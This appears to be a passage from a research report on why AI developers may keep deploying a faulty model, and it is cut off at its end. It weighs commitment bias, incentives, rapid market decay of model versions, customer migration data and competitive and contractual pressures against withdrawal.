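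Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate Staw's result, coincidentally also with 365 people, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists this failure alongside one attempt with mixed results. A preregistered repeat, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Together, these attempts make Staw's figures look more like the upper end of a small or fragile effect than a typical result.

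Armstrong and colleagues also made the more basic objection that Staw's students lacked the information to work out which division would give the better return, so a case could be made for either. Reinvesting in a division after a bad stretch is not a mistake if it needs the money to recover. To show that people stick with a bad choice, an experiment has to make clear that continuing is wrong.

### Managers deciding whether to drop a failing product

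Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, came closer to the situation of a company with a faulty model. Their participants were senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a new product after its launch had gone badly. Depending on the condition, between 45 and 100 percent kept it. When the researchers gave the same financial information to 20 academic experts, all 20 dropped it. The experts may have been better at reading financial tables, so the whole gap can't be put down to the executives' attachment. The executives did do better in the control condition, where 27 of 41 dropped the product. (The range of 45 to 100 percent, which Biyalogorsky and colleagues quote, evidently leaves this group out.)

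Boulding and colleagues then tested five decision aids:

- Better information did little to reduce the bias.
- Asking managers to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own also did little. Some simply ignored their rule when the time came.
- Committing them at launch to a rule fixed in advance worked much better.
- Bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still.

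None of these brought commitment down to the level of the control condition. Better information had only a weak effect, which matters for AI developers because they tend to respond to missed faults by adding tests and dashboards. If managers resemble these executives, a developer could know a great deal about a fault and still keep the model running. The main evidence for separating the decision from the product team is that bringing in a new decision maker worked.

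Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested that remedy on staff at a working organization rather than on students, and found conditional support for it. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the three researchers found no escalation bias in the staff's decisions, which concerned selling expenses, and suspected this was because the staff made such decisions regularly. Scheduled retirements of AI models may be free of the bias for the same reason, but companies rarely decide whether to pull a flagship model over a fault, so the bias may still affect that decision.

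### Interest or sincere belief

These studies don't establish whether managers persist with a product to protect their careers or because they still believe in it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers gave 142 participants, about two-thirds of them MBA students and the rest midlevel managers, a case about a company considering whether to spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for trucks. One group made the launch decision themselves and were told that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management. Those who chose to launch the valve became its brand manager. Participants in the other group gave anonymous opinions to a boss, who made the decision, and they then worked on a different project. Two years later in the story, the valve had a production problem that could not be corrected,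 and its market share was well below the forecast. The expected value of continuing was clearly less than the company could get by selling the machinery.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't favored a launch, or presumably wouldn't have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52 percent) kept the valve. The strongest predictor of keeping it was what participants now believed about its prospects, and those beliefs depended too much on what they had believed before the launch. People who had liked the valve at the start read the new figures too generously and gave less weight to whichever factor had turned out badly. This happened whether or not they had made the launch decision, so the researchers concluded that involvement in the first decision is not the main cause of escalation.

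If they are right, this is a serious problem for the incentive view, because a person with no bonus at stake might keep a faulty model deployed just as long as its product manager would, merely from having thought well of it at launch. It would also support the perception view, since the obstacle would be a failure to recognize the fault.

Their data do not settle the matter, however. Before they controlled for beliefs, the odds of keeping the valve were about 2.3 times as high for people who had made the launch decision. After they controlled for beliefs, the estimate was still about 2.2 times. It was no longer statistically significant, but mostly because it had become less precise. This is consistent with old beliefs and personal involvement both mattering. The promotion at stake was also imaginary, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people behave when they have real money at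 stake.

Sincere belief is probably harder to tell apart from self-interest in a company than in a laboratory, because companies tend to put enthusiasts in charge of products and give those same people the bonuses. A manager who sincerely thinks a fault is minor will write much the same memo as one who only pretends to think so.

### How commitment passes from a person to an institution

Ross and Staw (1993) pointed out in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* that almost all of this research concerns individuals. To study an organization, they examined the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years, the cost rose to more than $5 billion. The company then abandoned the plant under an agreement with New York State before it had ever begun operating.

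Ross and Staw used the case to test a theory that the reasons for continuing a project change over time. At first the project looks like a good investment. When it runs into trouble, the people who backed it want to justify themselves, privately and in front of others. Later the organization's finances and politics come to depend on the project, and this dependence can keep it going even after its original backers have left. Ross and Staw found support for this sequence at Shoreham.

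The company's finances show how the last stage works. In 1977, the year it had planned to finish the plant, the company postponed completion to 1980, and the estimated cost had passed $1 billion, according to News 12's *Power of the People*. The company repeatedly asked for higher electricity rates to pay for construction. Abandoning the plant would have meant telling customers that they had been paying for nothing, and telling lenders that a large part of the company's assets produced no power. A new executive who arrived in 1980 with no personal pride at stake would still have had to tell them this. Replacing the person in charge helped in the experiments, but it does much less once the company's finances depend on the project.

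The company ended Shoreham by negotiating with an outside party that had the power to settle who would bear the loss, not by changing its mind after a better forecast. A developer that had promised investors revenue from a single product might similarly need a government or a large partner to make withdrawal affordable, even if every manager involved wanted to stop.

The comparison has limits. Shoreham had cost billions before it earned anything, while a deployed model earns revenue from the day it launches, and the developer can reuse the chips after withdrawing it. Commitment to Shoreham also took more than a decade to spread through the utility, and similar commitment has less time to develop around a model that will be retired in a year or two. It could more easily form around something that outlasts any one version, such as a companion app or a contract to supply a government.

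### When continuing makes sense

A manager who keeps a suspect model running may be making a reasonable bet. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues simulated how organizations recommit resources to a project. The simulation produced the pattern that others call escalation even though nobody in it made a decision error, so a sensible decision to wait can look the same from outside as a stubborn one.

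Suppose a user reports a serious fault, the report has a 30 percent chance of being right, and a proper test will take a week. Withdrawing the model would cost the company $2 million whether it acts now or later. If the fault is real, leaving the model up during the test would cost another $3 million. The company should wait for the test, because waiting costs $1.5 million on average (30 percent of $5 million), less than the $2 million cost of withdrawing at once.

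If the week's damage would be $10 million instead, waiting costs $3.6 million on average and the company should withdraw the model immediately. But if $7 million of this damage falls on users who never sue, the company still counts a loss of only $3 million and still waits. Its decision is rational by its own accounts, and no manager has hidden or misjudged anything. So a company can have good reasons to continue even when continuing is unsafe.

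Waiting is reasonable only if it produces information. A company with good reason to wait will have ordered a test and decided which result would lead it to withdraw the model. If it repeatedly postpones the decision without ordering a test, or changes the threshold after the results arrive, that is better evidence of escalation than delay alone.

Research on sunk costs, meaning unrecoverable money or effort, supports some caution. Gwern's essay *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?* reviews this research and finds few clear signs that sunk costs cause real harm, since many apparent errors may be part of a learning strategy. Gwern makes a partial exception for big organizations, where sunk costs are probably a problem, though perhaps not a fixable one. AI developers are increasingly big organizations.

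### Why organizations abandon AI systems

The evidence so far comes from valves, advertising and a power plant. The closest study for AI, *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), examines why organizations decide against building an AI system, or stop building or using one. Chappidi and Singh reviewed earlier literature, searched a public database of AI incidents, and surveyed people who work on AI systems.

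Of the database's 2,109 entries, 91 described a system that its owner had actually abandoned, 77 of them after deployment. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or privacy contributed to 81 cases, while organizational dynamics contributed to three according to the text and ten according to the summary table. The database may undercount internal politics because it relies on public reports, and journalists can see a discriminatory output far more easily than an argument between executives.

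In the survey, 28 practitioners described 12 abandoned systems and five that their organizations continued but the respondents thought should have been stopped. Among the 12, five respondents cited insufficient sponsorship from leaders and five cited changed incentives or priorities. Seven of the 12 involved at least one of these factors. Ethical concerns came up in only three.

Chappidi and Singh link sponsorship to earlier research arguing that digital tools in health systems need both an internal champion and an executive sponsor to succeed. That research does not show champions blocking the withdrawal of a bad system. Still, if projects often end when leaders stop backing them, continued backing may protect some projects that ought to end. Lewis's findings on US agencies also suggest this. The inference is weak for deployed models, because only one of the 12 abandoned systems had reached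 deployment. A system that has not launched needs a sponsor to keep it funded, whereas a deployed one may have its own revenue and depend less on its sponsor.

The five systems that continued are more relevant to the question, but they are a small sample. In one case, the respondent had warned that the system might hallucinate (produce false statements) when extracting details from leases, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first," and the work went ahead. The pressure came from a customer, which fits the dependence view better than the incentive view. Most respondents also reported no formal process for deciding whether to build or abandon a system, so a manager who wanted to raise a doubt may have had no obvious way to do so.

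The reasons an organization gives for withdrawing a model may also mislead. Stanford researchers took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for spreading misinformation, and the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that cost can be the more persuasive argument for stopping, even when a system has known ethical problems. Citing cost makes withdrawal easier for a manager whose reputation depends on the launch, because it does not require admitting that the launch was a mistake.

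Chappidi and Singh call for further research on what prevents abandonment. A good place to start would be some of the cases they excluded, in which owners suspended a system and then brought it back, or changed a feature and kept the system running. Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept selling the rest. Either company may have fixed the problem, or people inside it may have argued for a smaller change in place of a full withdrawal. Finding out would require records of who proposed the compromise and what they stood to lose if the company withdrew the whole product.

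## The view that models lose value so fast that companies retire them willingly

The inertia and incentive views both assume that a deployed model stays valuable to the people around it. According to the turnover view, customers leave it for newer models within months, so hardly anyone inside the company has a reason to object to retiring it. There is now good evidence that customers do leave this fast, at least those who can switch easily.

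### How quickly a model version loses its market

A model's weights do not wear out, so any fall in its value has to come from better alternatives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures that fall with records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models by changing one string of text in a program. The paper reconstructs weekly sales from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's public pages and, for the latest weeks, from OpenRouter's own data service. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

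They define a model version as a specific set of trained weights with its own release date, name and price, so an alias does not count as one long-lived product. A version's revenue is the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) it processes, multiplied by the posted price. Its revenue share is that amount divided by the revenue of all paid versions in the same week. A frontier version is one that ranked in the top tenth of available versions by capability when it appeared.

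Customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so Zhang and colleagues compared each version's later share with its share at four weeks old. The median frontier version had lost half its share twelve weeks after that point, three-quarters after twenty weeks, and 96 percent after a year.

A regression on 62 frontier versions gives an average decay of 0.070 log points a week, which means that the fraction of the share remaining after *t* weeks is *e* to the power −0.070*t*:

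- After 4 weeks, *e*^−0.28, or about 76 percent, remains.
- After 12 weeks, *e*^−0.84, or about 43 percent, remains.
- After 52 weeks, *e*^−3.64, or about 3 percent, remains.

(The median version declined a little more slowly than this average, which is why it still had half its share at twelve weeks.)

A company therefore has the most to lose from withdrawing a model in its first weeks, which is also when a fault that testing missed would call for withdrawal. In a market that isn't growing, a model's remaining revenue shrinks at the same rate as its share. Withdrawing a version four weeks after its launch period would give up about three-quarters of the revenue it had left to earn when that period ended, while withdrawing it a year after the period would give up about 3 percent.

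A company may also withdraw a version before it has paid for itself. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a frontier training run at $100 million to $1 billion. They estimate that to repay that cost, a version has to reach annualized revenue of roughly $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch. An executive who withdraws it in its second month may have to explain why the company didn't recover the cost of training it.

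### Why the decline is so steep

Most of the loss is outside the developer's control. Newer versions from rivals took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own later versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between its versions, and price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss. The four flagship models that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely each faced a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks.

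A developer's own release can still quickly displace its predecessor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its next model, although comparable rival models also came out in those weeks. Anyone at Anthropic whose standing depended on that version would have had very little left to defend a month later.

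Zhang and colleagues use the formula θ(1 − *s*)*g* to explain how fast a version loses market share, where θ is how strongly demand responds to capability, *s* is the version's market share, and *g* is how fast frontier capability grows. They estimate θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability, so a model that is one standard deviation better gets about fifteen times the share. Frontier capability grew by about 1.03 standard deviations a year. For a version with a typical share of 1.6 percent, the formula gives a loss of 2.78 log points a year, close to the 2.56 they measured separately.

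If progress slowed, models would keep their value for longer. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if every company selling proprietary models stopped improving them, each would still lose 0.53 log points a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each would keep about 59 percent of its share after a year, compared with 6 percent at the rate of 2.78. An industry-wide slowdown would give each deployed model more time to acquire defenders, though it might be good for safety in other ways.

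### When developers announce a retirement

Zhang and colleagues also matched sales to the retirement schedules that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish. The median time from release to shutdown was 16 months, the same as in Ku and Siddiqui's smaller census. Developers issued the final notice a median of 11 months after release. By then the model version had fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak share and had earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. Retiring a model at that stage costs the developer little, particularly as few customers change provider afterward.

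This fits the turnover view, although developers do not retire old versions quickly. The median retired version stayed in service for eight months after its share had fallen below a tenth of its peak. Notice periods account for part of that time. Developers may also keep an old version running for its remaining customers, and a version with little traffic doesn't need many servers. A few employees fighting to keep the old model could also cause the delay, and sales records cannot rule this out.

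### A falling share of a growing market

A model that loses market share can still earn as much as before if the market grows enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Zhang and colleagues found that, among 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after entry, the median version earned only 8 percent less than it had around its fifth week. The fall was 39 percent under another definition of the frontier, which compares each version only with others released in the same week.

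Those figures overstate how well the typical model kept its value, because they leave out versions that developers withdrew earlier, which had lost share faster. OpenRouter also grew faster than the AI companies. If it had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the median surviving version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

The table below applies the average decay of 0.070 to two rates of market growth. The slower rate is the growth of Anthropic's total revenue, about 4.5-fold a year. These are rough calculations from the study's rates.

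| Weeks after the launch period | Share remaining | Revenue remaining if the market grows like Anthropic's revenue | Revenue remaining if the market grows like OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| 12 | 43% | 61% | 81% |
| 26 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| 52 | 3% | 12% | 41% |

The last figure is well below what the surviving versions earned, because the average rate includes versions that did not last a year.

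How willingly people give up a model probably depends on whether they track its market share or its revenue. An executive deciding where to invest sees that the model now has a very small share of the market, while an account manager with a dollar target sees that after six months it might still bring in a third to two-thirds of what it did at launch. The fall in share is therefore better evidence that top management will accept a model's retirement than that the sales team will.

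Growth also means that a faulty model may not fade away by itself. Developers rarely change a version's posted price, so a version with steady revenue has roughly steady use. Its share could fall by 90 percent while it still answered about as many requests as before, with the same fault.

### Uses and customers for which models last longer

The headline rate mostly reflects programming, which makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic. A frontier version's share of programming use halves in nine weeks. Halving takes 29 weeks in role-play, where people converse with invented characters, and 38 weeks in health. In translation, the share does not decline during the first year.

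| Use | Decay per week, in log points | Share remaining after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.081 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.037 | 15% |
| Role-play | 0.024 | 29% |
| Health | 0.018 | 39% |

(The last column again assumes a constant rate.)

Demand for models used in programming responds most strongly to capability, presumably because a coding agent fails when its model fails. People who use a model for conversation may care more about its manner than its test scores. Zhang and colleagues caution that in role-play, health and translation, customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year, so the measured rates understate how fast use falls later. Even so, the difference between uses is large enough that a model that gives bad medical advice or encourages an unhealthy attachment could keep its users, and the staff who serve them, much longer than the average suggests.

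OpenRouter's data also leave out developers' own consumer products and large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested and approved a particular version to switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's users. They expect use of old models to fall at least as fast in consumer products as on OpenRouter, because these products usually switch everyone to the new model at release.

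When a developer changes the default model in a consumer product, use of the old one falls sharply whether or not people wanted to leave it, so the drop is weaker evidence of lost interest than it seems. GPT-4o accounted for less than 1 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue a year after its launch, yet many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI removed it that summer.

### How a factory rule took Intel out of memory chips

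If a company does hold on to a declining product, competition for some scarce resource may still force it out. The best-known example is Intel's exit from DRAMs, a kind of memory chip that the company had pioneered. In the early 1980s Intel made DRAMs and microprocessors in the same factories, and it had a monthly procedure for dividing up the capacity. Christensen and Donovan (2008), in *The Processes of Strategy Development and Implementation*, describe how it worked:

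1. The sales department forecast how much of each product it could ship.
2. The accountants ranked the products by gross margin per wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips.
3. Production schedulers gave the top product all the capacity it needed to meet its forecast, then did the same for the next, and so on. The product at the bottom got whatever was left.

When Japanese manufacturers cut the price of memory chips, DRAMs fell to the bottom of the list and stayed there. Microprocessors faced less competition and stayed at the top. Each month the schedulers moved capacity from DRAMs to microprocessors, although no executive had told them to change the company's strategy. Meanwhile, Intel's leaders were still putting two-thirds of the research budget into DRAMs, which they believed drove the technology for everything else. By 1984 DRAMs were down to 3 percent of Intel's volume.

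Robert Burgelman made this case famous with a 1994 study, *Fading Memories*. According to *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), Burgelman claimed that middle managers had in effect chosen to leave the DRAM market in 1983 and 1984, and that Intel's leaders, Gordon Moore and Andrew Grove, endorsed the choice afterwards. The people attached to the old product were at the top, whereas managers are usually pictured struggling against reluctant staff. The rule got around the leaders because it didn't depend on their opinion of memory chips.

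Lécuyer's own account gives Intel's leaders a larger role. In November 1984, Moore and Grove decided not to manufacture a newly designed DRAM and stopped investing in the technology. A year later, they announced that Intel would stop supplying DRAMs altogether. The subtitle of *No exit* (2005), another study of how companies leave a business, refers to "the failure of bottom-up strategic processes."

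The two accounts of Intel are compatible if shrinking a product and ending it are separate steps. The schedulers could cut DRAM production to almost nothing, but they had no power over the research budget. The allocation rule may also get too much credit for Intel's exit. According to Lécuyer, most American chipmakers abandoned DRAMs in 1985, and Intel was selling its own at a loss, so the price war would probably have forced Intel out of DRAMs whatever its allocation rule.

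### Whether scarce computing power does the same for AI models

An AI developer's equivalent of a wafer is time on the specialized chips that run its models. All the leading companies are short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Google and Anthropic have cited limited capacity as a reason for restricting or retiring older models.

The clearest case is Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which the company announced in March 2026 that it would shut down. OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*. Like Intel, OpenAI reportedly took resources away from the product before announcing the exit. It moved Sora's computing resources to a new model for coding and business products, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Exits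 Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Sora also had supporters inside OpenAI. Its team proposed training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, possibly as an alternative to the app. OpenAI rejected the proposal because of the cost and gave up video generation, which effectively ended a partnership in which Disney was to invest up to $1 billion. Sora's prominence and the Disney deal did not save it once executives wanted the chips for something else.

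This supports the turnover view, but Sora was an easy product to give up. It was losing roughly $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen to less than half their peak of about a million. There is also no sign that the choice came from a routine procedure. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told employees the week before that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business customers. OpenAI's leaders had already changed their priorities, unlike Intel's, who still favored memory chips when the schedulers acted.

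Tangermann reports in *Slopped Out* that, according to the Journal, OpenAI withdrew Sora to free computing power, not because of the expense or legal risk. Copyright holders had complained about Sora soon after launch, but it was not withdrawn over a fault.

A rule like Intel's would do little against a faulty model that makes money. Suppose a developer has 100 racks of servers and ranks its models by monthly earnings per rack. Its new assistant earns $50,000 per rack and has enough customers to fill 70 racks. An older model earns $30,000 per rack and could fill 40. The rule gives the assistant 70 racks and the older model the remaining 30. Then safety staff discover a serious fault in the assistant that customers haven't noticed. Its earnings don't change, so it keeps all 70 racks.

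The developer could deduct an estimate of the assistant's harm, say $25,000 per rack. The assistant would then rank second, and the older model would get the 40 racks it can fill, leaving the assistant with 60. To remove the assistant, the company would have to estimate the harm at more than $50,000 per rack or decide separately to withdraw it.

Even old AI models may not fall in such a ranking the way Intel's DRAMs did. Those memory chips became unprofitable because their price collapsed. Old AI models mostly keep their posted prices but lose customers, so the remaining requests can be about as profitable as before, unless the old model is much less efficient to run. Scarce computing power is a better reason to drop an expensive product like Sora than an old text model with little traffic.

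### When the model is new and profitable

Routine retirement suggests that people inside the company seldom defend an old version for long. It also shows that a developer owns more important things than any one version. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a version from the data, methods and pretrained models that the company carries into its next release. A developer's lead in capability shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or roughly 40 to 50 percent, far more slowly than a version loses its market. A company can withdraw a version and keep most of what it learned by building it.

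However, these retirements happen when almost nothing is at stake. Based on the same figures, the people around a model in its first three months have a strong reason to resist withdrawing it. The figures also suggest that the hardest time to withdraw a model is well before the middle of its life. A version that will be in service for 16 months reaches half its peak share after 2.3 months, and by then other teams have had time to build on it. In a fast-growing market, the difficult period would last longer because revenue holds up after the model loses its share.

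Fast turnover might even encourage delay. A product manager can propose keeping a faulty model available until its successor is ready in a month or two, rather than oppose withdrawing it. This sounds reasonable and avoids an embarrassing announcement, but it keeps the model in use during the weeks when its market share is largest. The successor may not fix the problem either. Developers often release several versions from one pretrained model, so a fault in the shared model could outlast the version where it was first noticed.

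## The view that customers and competitors are the real obstacle

According to the dependence view, a developer could find it hard to withdraw a faulty model even if all its staff were willing, because customers have built on it and rivals are ready to take those customers. If this view is right, taking the decision away from the product team would help little, since whoever made it instead would face the same customers.

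### Why organizations give way to those they depend on

The view rests on resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organization needs things that others control, such as money, supplies and permission to operate, so it tends to do what those others want. How far it gives way depends on three conditions:

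- The resource is important, either because it is a large part of what the organization takes in or because the organization can't function without it. A hospital spends far more on wages than on electricity but would have to close without either.
- The outside party has discretion over the resource and can decide who gets it and on what terms.
- Few alternative sources exist.

If a customer and its supplier need each other equally, neither can easily dictate to the other.

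An AI developer should therefore be most responsive to a few large partners. A cloud company that provides most of the developer's chips meets all three conditions, while a corporate customer that brings in 5 percent of revenue meets them partly. A single chat subscriber has no leverage, though subscribers can gain some by organizing, as the Keep4o movement did over GPT-4o.

The theory also applies inside the organization, where departments that deal with its most pressing dependence gain power over the others. In 1974, Salancik and Pfeffer studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois and found that those bringing in more outside grants and contracts had more power. Powerful departments also got more of the budget than their teaching load explained.

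At an AI developer, sales and product teams deal with customers, so they pass outside pressure on to the rest of the company. An account manager who argues against withdrawing a model may be accurately reporting that a bank will cancel its contract. But these teams have influence because the company depends on such customers, which gives the teams a reason to exaggerate the customers' anger.

### Telling outside pressure from inside interest

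Internal resistance and pressure from customers and competitors can both lead someone in a meeting to say, "We'll lose the account." Separating the two requires cases where only one is present.

When only the developer's own staff use a model, any resistance to withdrawing it has to come from inside, because it has no customers. Timing also helps distinguish internal resistance from customer pressure. Account managers who object before speaking to any customers are relying on a guess or on their own interest.

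A company could also test this deliberately by promising customers full compensation for a withdrawal while leaving sales bonuses at risk, then protecting the bonuses but not compensating customers when it withdraws a similar product. The objections were probably about customers if they fade when customers are compensated, and about bonuses if they fade only when the bonuses are safe. The test would be imperfect because compensated customers renew more contracts, which protects the bonuses too.

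The easiest check is to compare forecasts with results. A sales team that repeatedly predicts heavy losses from retirements, and is repeatedly wrong, is either misjudging its customers or exaggerating. The comparison requires knowing what customers do when their model is retired.

### What customers do when a model is retired

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined this by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a program) that moved an application off a retired model. The 22 search phrases combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate." The search returned 22,555 commits made between 2024 and 2026 in 17,703 projects.

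Kim then matched the commits to retirement dates published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and dropped those that moved toward the retired model or mentioned it only in passing. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down. Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 and judged only 62 percent to be genuine migrations. Many of the others updated a list of models. False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown, so Kim reweighted the results to correct for this.

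After the correction, an estimated 82 percent of migrations came after the shutdown date (95 percent confidence interval, 79 to 84), compared with 72 percent uncorrected. Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements did no better at later ones, though they fixed the problem sooner.

Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, 40 percent were repairs to a working product and 45 percent were planned changes that mentioned no failure. Emergency repairs were therefore roughly a third of all migrations, so the 82 percent figure does not mean that 82 percent of applications broke. Some failures went unnoticed for weeks because the application hid the error. For example, one program that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

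Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. Anthropic gave customers 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89 percent of their migrations were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it shut down its Assistants API, a service for building assistants, and 13 percent of those migrations were late. In Kim's regression, the coefficient on the natural logarithm of notice is −1.36, so tripling the notice multiplies the odds of a late migration by 3^−1.36, or about 0.22. Going from 60 days to 180 would reduce a late share of 89 percent to about 64 percent.

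That estimate looks more precise than it is because the regression draws on many commits but few retirements. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, just short of statistical significance. Three OpenAI models with about six months' notice had uncorrected late shares of 59, 79 and 97 percent. The Assistants API also required customers to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have made them plan ahead. The data support the claim that a year's notice is much better than two months', but provide weaker evidence about periods in between.

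Most customers given two months' notice of a model's retirement adapt only once the model is no longer available, so a planned retirement affects them much like a sudden one. Withdrawing a faulty model overnight may therefore add less disruption than the developer's sales team expects, provided customers have another model to switch to.

### How much business a developer might lose

Most customers went to the same developer's next model. Of the 2,236 migrations that named a destination, only 8 percent were to another provider, and another 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first. Kim found that 7 percent of programmers switched whether or not they reported that something had broken, so a bad experience did not seem to make them leave.

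This is fairly strong evidence against the fear that any retirement sends customers to rivals. But it covers only public code, and large companies with negotiated contracts may behave differently. It also counts applications rather than dollars, and misses customers who abandoned their product.

In the sales records that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the share that a leading model lost in its first year. This can still be consistent with the 8 percent if customers switch providers because a rival offers something better, rather than because their old model was retired. In that case, a developer that retires a model loses few customers as long as its own successor is competitive.

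A developer that suddenly withdraws a model over a fault often has no comparable model to replace it. Customers may then find it easiest to switch to a rival's model. In 93 percent of the migrations Kim examined, programmers simply replaced one model name with another in the same place. O'Brien and colleagues expect customers to be especially likely to leave during a long outage, when another company's service is working.

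The size of the loss depends on how capable the fallback model is. A rough estimate from Zhang and colleagues' figures is that a model half a standard deviation less capable, or about six months behind at the pace they measured, would attract only about a quarter of the share of the model it replaced. The customers they studied could switch unusually easily, so a loss of three-quarters is probably near the upper end. Nobody seems to have measured the loss from a sudden withdrawal, which could be almost anywhere between Kim's 8 percent and three-quarters.

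### When a rival keeps its model running

Withdrawing a model is harder when rivals' models have the same fault and the rivals do nothing about it. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a coordination problem, because the cautious firm loses money by withdrawing its model while its careless rivals profit, at least until a serious incident.

A simple example shows when this traps both firms. Developers A and B each expect to earn $100 million this quarter, and both discover the same fault in their models. Taking a model down for repairs costs its developer $10 million in lost use, while leaving it up costs an expected $20 million in compensation and legal fees. If only one developer withdraws its model, it loses a further $30 million of business to the other.

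| Earnings in $ millions | B withdraws | B keeps its model running |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws | A 90, B 90 | A 60, B 110 |
| A keeps its model running | A 110, B 60 | A 80, B 80 |

A and B each earn more by keeping their model running, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep their models running and earn $80 million, although both would have earned $90 million if they had withdrawn them together.

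The result depends on how much business moves. If only $8 million moved, in line with Kim's 8 percent, a developer that withdrew alone would earn $82 million, more than the $80 million from leaving the model up. Each developer would then do better by withdrawing, whatever the other did. In this example, leaving the model up would earn more only if more than $10 million moved, which is the difference between the cost of keeping the faulty model and the cost of repairing it.

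A sales team's forecast can decide whether a company withdraws a model, even if nobody disputes that the model is faulty. Executives have a commercial reason to wait for their rivals to act first if they believe 30 percent of customers will leave, but not if they believe 8 percent will, and in both cases their calculation leaves out harm to people who can't sue.

O'Brien and colleagues add two further concerns. A firm may expect open-weight models to gain the same dangerous ability soon, so that withdrawing its own model would delay the danger only briefly. Firms may also play down risks before release because of competition, so that more faults reach customers. In 2023 they found evidence both for and against this second concern. Staff at leading companies described delaying releases for safety tests, while journalists reported rushed releases.

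### Contracts that promise availability

Customers who depend on a model can also get its availability guaranteed in a contract. In service agreements, suppliers often promise that a system will be available for a minimum percentage of the time, or that they will resolve problems within a set number of hours. A promise of 99.9 percent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A developer that took a model down for three days in that month would provide only 90 percent, and might owe compensation to every customer with such a clause.

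O'Brien and colleagues worry mostly that, after a model is withdrawn, a contract of this kind will put pressure on the developer to bring it back before it is safe. They recommend that such contracts include exceptions for extraordinary situations. Without one, a manager who wants the model restored can argue that the developer has a legal duty to restore it, which is harder to answer than a complaint about revenue.

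These contractual obligations are only partly external. The developer's own sales and legal staff negotiated them, and may have given up an exception to close a deal. A company that later says its contracts prevent a withdrawal is partly describing its own earlier choices, so contracts are weaker evidence for the dependence view than they appear.

A contract also can't prevent all the harm that withdrawing a model causes. A developer can require customers to keep a backup, but O'Brien and colleagues note that some won't, or will build an inadequate one. If one of those customers is an ambulance service, even a developer that doesn't care about the revenue may reasonably hesitate to cut it off.

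### A customer that tried to leave: the US government and Claude

The US government's attempt to stop using Claude in 2026 is an example of a customer trying to end its dependence on a model. The government acted because of a dispute over terms, not a fault in the model, and the supplier wanted to keep supplying it. But the case shows how quickly a large organization can give up a model when its leaders want to.

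The US Department of Defense, which its leaders now prefer to call the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic insisted on prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted no such limits. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that, during the negotiations, a senior official said ending the relationship would require "an orderly replacement."

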